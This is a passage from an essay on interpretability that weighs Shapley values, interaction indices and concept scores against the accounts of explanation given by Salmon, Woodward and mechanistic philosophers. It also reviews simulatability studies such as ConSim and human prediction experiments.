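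Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test, such as using the scores to decide whether raising a feature raises the output. For continuous features and models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no way of deciding from the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be informative about many trained networks. But Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers made the mistake of taking Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on the results.

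The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which matters for concept scores because the logit is linear in the last hidden layer. There, a contribution of 11.44 from an activation of 5.2 means that the logit rises by 2.2 per unit of activation, whatever the other concepts are. A reader who has the contributions and activations, and knows that the relationship is linear, can predict the logit for any combination of concepts. The argument against scores therefore fails in this layer, but only because the reader knows about the linearity, which isn't in the scores.

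### What interactions restore

Defenders of scores can reply that the list was too short. For two concepts, the Shapley values φ₁ and φ₂, the pairwise interaction I and the output with neither concept are enough to recover the whole function. For example,

value(first only) = value(neither) + φ₁ − I/2

This gives 0 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for AND and 0 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for OR. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes a rule that makes the interaction easier to interpret. The interaction is the first concept's Shapley value when the second is always present, minus its Shapley value when the second is always absent. That is 1 − 0 = 1 for AND and 0 − 1 = −1 for OR.

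With three or more concepts, different models can have the same Shapley values and the same pairwise interactions. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) points out that in a majority vote, the Shapley interaction is zero for every pair, although the features clearly interact. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of "striped", "hoofed" and "maned" are present, and 0 otherwise. Without a mane, stripes and hooves are both necessary, and their interaction is +1. With a mane, either is enough, and their interaction is −1. The Shapley interaction is the average of the two, which is 0. A model that adds 1/3 to the output for each concept present has the same Shapley values and pairwise interactions. But if a photograph has only stripes, adding hooves raises the output by 1 in the majority vote and by 1/3 in the other model.

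Terms for larger groups remove this ambiguity. According to *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023), a sum of AND and OR effects can always account for a model's output. The list of terms can be very long, however, because 25 concepts have about 33.6 million subsets. A list that long merely restates the model's outputs unless nearly all of its terms are close to zero.

A set of numbers may sometimes be an explanation. *SPEX* (2025) searches for the interactions that matter in a language model's input. On long inputs, removing the parts it ranked highest changed the output more than removing those chosen by methods that score each part separately. In one example, people had marked three sentences that together contained the answer to a question, and SPEX identified those three as the most important three-way interaction.

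The other reply is that nobody needs to know everything a model would do. To find out whether this photograph would still be labelled "zebra" without its stripes, one can run the model on the ablated activation. A total Sobol index of zero shows that a concept makes no difference under a given range of masks, whereas a Shapley value of zero doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise advise stating the task first and then querying the model repeatedly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) would restrict Shapley values to narrow settings in which they have a clear interpretation.

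This reply seems right, and it weakens the first premise. An explanation only has to cover the changes that someone is asking about. But this also means that an analyst has to choose the question before computing a score.

### Three accounts of explanation

The premise that explanations concern change is a philosophical position. The leading account in the mid-twentieth century was Carl Hempel's, which held that an explanation is an argument showing that an event was to be expected. Salmon (1971) gave a counterexample in *Statistical Explanation*. John Jones regularly took his wife's birth control pills, and no man who regularly takes them becomes pregnant, so Jones did not become pregnant. The argument is sound but explains nothing, because the pills made no difference.

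Salmon proposed that an explanation is a set of probability statements. To explain why a member of some class has a property, one divides the class into groups, gives the probability of the property in each, and states which group the member belongs to. Each group must be homogeneous, meaning that dividing it further would not change the probability, and different groups must have different probabilities. For photographs labelled by an AND function of two concepts, the groups are "both present", where the label has probability 1, and "at least one missing", where it has probability 0. For OR, the corresponding groups are "at least one present" and "neither present". Salmon's account therefore distinguishes AND from OR, which Shapley values do not, using only numbers and a description of the groups.

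Different causal structures can produce the same statistical pattern. A falling barometer precedes a storm because low pressure causes both, and once the pressure is known, the barometer adds nothing to a forecast. The same would be true if the barometer caused the low pressure and the low pressure caused the storm. Salmon wrote of his statistical account, "What more could one ask of an explanation?" Woodward, in *Explanation*, replies that one could ask for causes. Salmon had said that he would have serious misgivings about his account if causation could not be analysed statistically, and by 1984 he had given up trying to analyse it that way.

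On Woodward's account, an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) applies this account to machine learning. It argues that a satisfactory explanation needs both examples of changes to the input features and a generalisation that relates those features to the prediction and stays approximately true when they change. Examples alone aren't enough because they don't reveal the form of the relation or any interactions between features. An analyst can change a network's inputs directly, which is harder to do with a natural system such as the weather.

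In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) ask how a change comes about. They define a mechanism as entities and activities whose organisation regularly produces a result from some starting conditions. A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps between the stages, and they call a description with gaps a sketch. A biochemist's 1953 diagram of how cells make proteins was a sketch because it included the energy supply but no step that put the amino acids in order.

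They developed this account for molecular biology and neurobiology and left open whether it applies elsewhere. A neural network is an unusual case because its weights already give every arithmetical step, but we still lack a description at a level people can follow. Such a description can be intelligible without being true. For example, James Watson once proposed that amino acids fitted into holes in RNA, which would have explained their order if the holes had existed. Convincing names for random directions in a network could mislead people in the same way.

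### Four scores against the three accounts

The table shows what each score contributes under each account.

| Score | Statistical relevance | Dependence under intervention | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value of activations | Nothing about the probability of an output | Nothing about the effect on the output | How widely one part varies |
| TCAV score | No probability of the output given the concept | How often a tiny step raises the output, but not by how much | No steps between concept and output |
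| Shapley value | An average over groups that Salmon would keep apart | An average effect, which can be the same for AND and OR | No steps between concept and output |
| Concept probability | Which group the photograph probably belongs to | Nothing about the effect on the output | Whether a concept may be present at the start |

None of the four is an explanation by itself. A singular value of a weight matrix at least describes an effect, but only on one layer's output. Lampinen and colleagues adopt the view that activity represents something only if an observer can reliably decode that thing from the activity and changing the activity alters behaviour as expected. A large singular value doesn't establish that either condition holds.

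The concept probability comes closest to Salmon's account because it is one of the parts he requires. A hard concept bottleneck model supplies the rest, since it also gives the probability of each label for each combination of concepts. Inputs with the same combination of predicted concepts form a homogeneous group because the label predictor receives only those concepts. Users can also change the concepts and see the label change, so the model comes close to meeting Woodward's requirement too. FLUENT's rules look similar, but the classifier may not follow them.

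Recent philosophical work on interpretability adds a requirement about length. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes explanations in terms of their power to compress and to communicate understanding that generalises. "All 25 concepts must be present" meets this standard because it replaces 33.6 million cases with one sentence without losing information. The 25 Shapley values are also short, but the rule "at least one must be present" gives the same values. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) characterises mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace causal mechanisms, and can turn out to be false. A score of 0.5 meets few of these conditions until someone states what it predicts.

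### Can someone predict the model?

For Salmon, explaining an event meant giving the best possible grounds for predicting it. This suggests a practical test, called simulatability, which measures how well someone who is given the explanation can predict the model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this test. In forward simulation, someone predicts the output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they first see an input with its output and explanation, then predict what happens when the input changes. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what Woodward requires.

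*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran forward simulations with language models in place of people. The simulator, usually GPT-4o-mini, received a description of a text classification task and, in some versions, a list of the important concepts for each class. In most versions, it next received example texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction. It then predicted the classifier's output for new texts, which came without explanations because these could have revealed the output. The score was the share of the simulator's predictions that matched the classifier's.

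Poché and colleagues gave the simulator levels of importance instead of raw scores. They computed gradient times input for each concept, left out concepts with low scores, and sorted the rest into four levels. In one version, they described each concept by the five words that activated it most. In another, they matched it to a label suggested by a more advanced language model. The labels generally worked less well.

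The main experiment covered 24,560 settings and cost about $7. Scores from different datasets or classifiers aren't comparable, so Poché and colleagues counted how often each method beat each of the others in the same setting. The table gives the resulting ranks for four tasks: identifying occupations from biographies, judging film reviews from two collections, and identifying emotions in tweets.

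| Source of concepts | Biographies | IMDB reviews | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | Tweets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative factorization | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Independent component analysis | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Individual units | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| No explanation | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Principal component analysis | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
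| Singular value decomposition | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Overall, explanations based on singular vectors were worse than no explanation. Two Gemini models gave similar rankings on a smaller set of experiments. But when the simulator had the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference to its accuracy. They clearly helped only when Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0".

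*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests why. It broadly reproduced the ranking with newer simulators, then examined how they arrived at their answers. The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. Simulators that received only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which means they matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier. Explanations added little to these scores.

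For one set of biographies, the singular value decomposition described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while the sparse autoencoder used words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Telling the simulator explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

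Hiding the class names created another shortcut. Poché and colleagues added a control whose only concepts were the class names, so the explanation for Class_0 was "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it contains no information about how the classifier works. Non-negative factorization's lead in the 2025 ranking could therefore come partly from concepts that reveal the class rather than explain the classifier. The simulators in the follow-up had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones might use explanations better, but they might also solve the task better without explanations.

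### Human predictions

There is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same way. The main early human study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), tested heat maps of important pixels with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. How much a given method helped varied widely between scenarios. Fel later reported that CRAFT's concepts were useful to participants in the same kind of experiment.

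*VisionLogic* (2025) used this design to compare its own concepts with those of CRAFT and an older method, ACE, as well as with heat maps and no explanation. In a scenario about detecting bias in a model that distinguishes huskies from wolves, participants predicted the model's behavior significantly better with VisionLogic than in any other condition (p = 0.03 against no explanation, p < 0.001 against CRAFT). If the groups were of similar size and equally variable, participants with CRAFT's explanations probably did worse than those with none. A method that helps in one experiment may therefore not help in another.

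People can take the same shortcut as language models, by naming the bird instead of predicting the model's answer. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) therefore records separately whether participants choose the model's answer and whether they choose the correct species. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people and language models make predictions before and after they see an explanation, which shows how much they could predict without it.

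People may learn more when they can change the concepts themselves. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts and lay people used concept bottleneck models. About half of the experts' changes corrected errors, and the rest adjusted features. The experts made fewer changes over time, which the study attributes to a growing understanding of the model, though boredom could have the same effect. Among lay people with an accurate model, nearly 75% of interventions changed whether a concept was present, and their recall of the concepts eventually improved. The study also notes the drawback that users have to keep probing the model, which may not be practical or occur to them.

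### A finished product or raw material?

Someone who audits models may not need a complete account of how they work. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new diagnostic model depends more than the old one on a watermark in its X-rays. Removing the watermark from the same 1,000 X-rays might change the predicted probability of disease by an average of 0.02 in the old model and 0.15 in the new one. The hospital can conclude from those two numbers that the new model depends more on the watermark, and it can repeat the measurement for every later version. Complete accounts of the two models would take far longer to produce and be harder to compare.

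This is a strong case for compact numbers, but some numbers can mislead. Suppose the watermark adds a variance of 1 to the output of both models, and everything else independently adds 9 in the old model and 3 in the new one. The watermark's Sobol index rises from 10% to 25%, although its effect hasn't changed. Comparing activations can mislead too. Lampinen and colleagues found that the activations of a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to those of a network trained only on the easy task, and very different from those of one trained only on the hard task.

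The opposing view is that numbers are only evidence from which someone builds an explanation. Machamer and colleagues accept that statistical relations help describe mechanisms, but they consider a description that uses only inputs, outputs and changes of state "artificial and impoverished". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers' continuing help to clarify its concepts, but it doesn't settle this dispute.

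When the goal is explanation rather than auditing, the evidence view seems correct wherever the output isn't a simple function of the concepts. If removing either stripes or hooves lowers an output from 1 to 0, an analyst might propose the rule that both must be present. That rule goes beyond the two measurements and needs its own test, such as removing both concepts at once.
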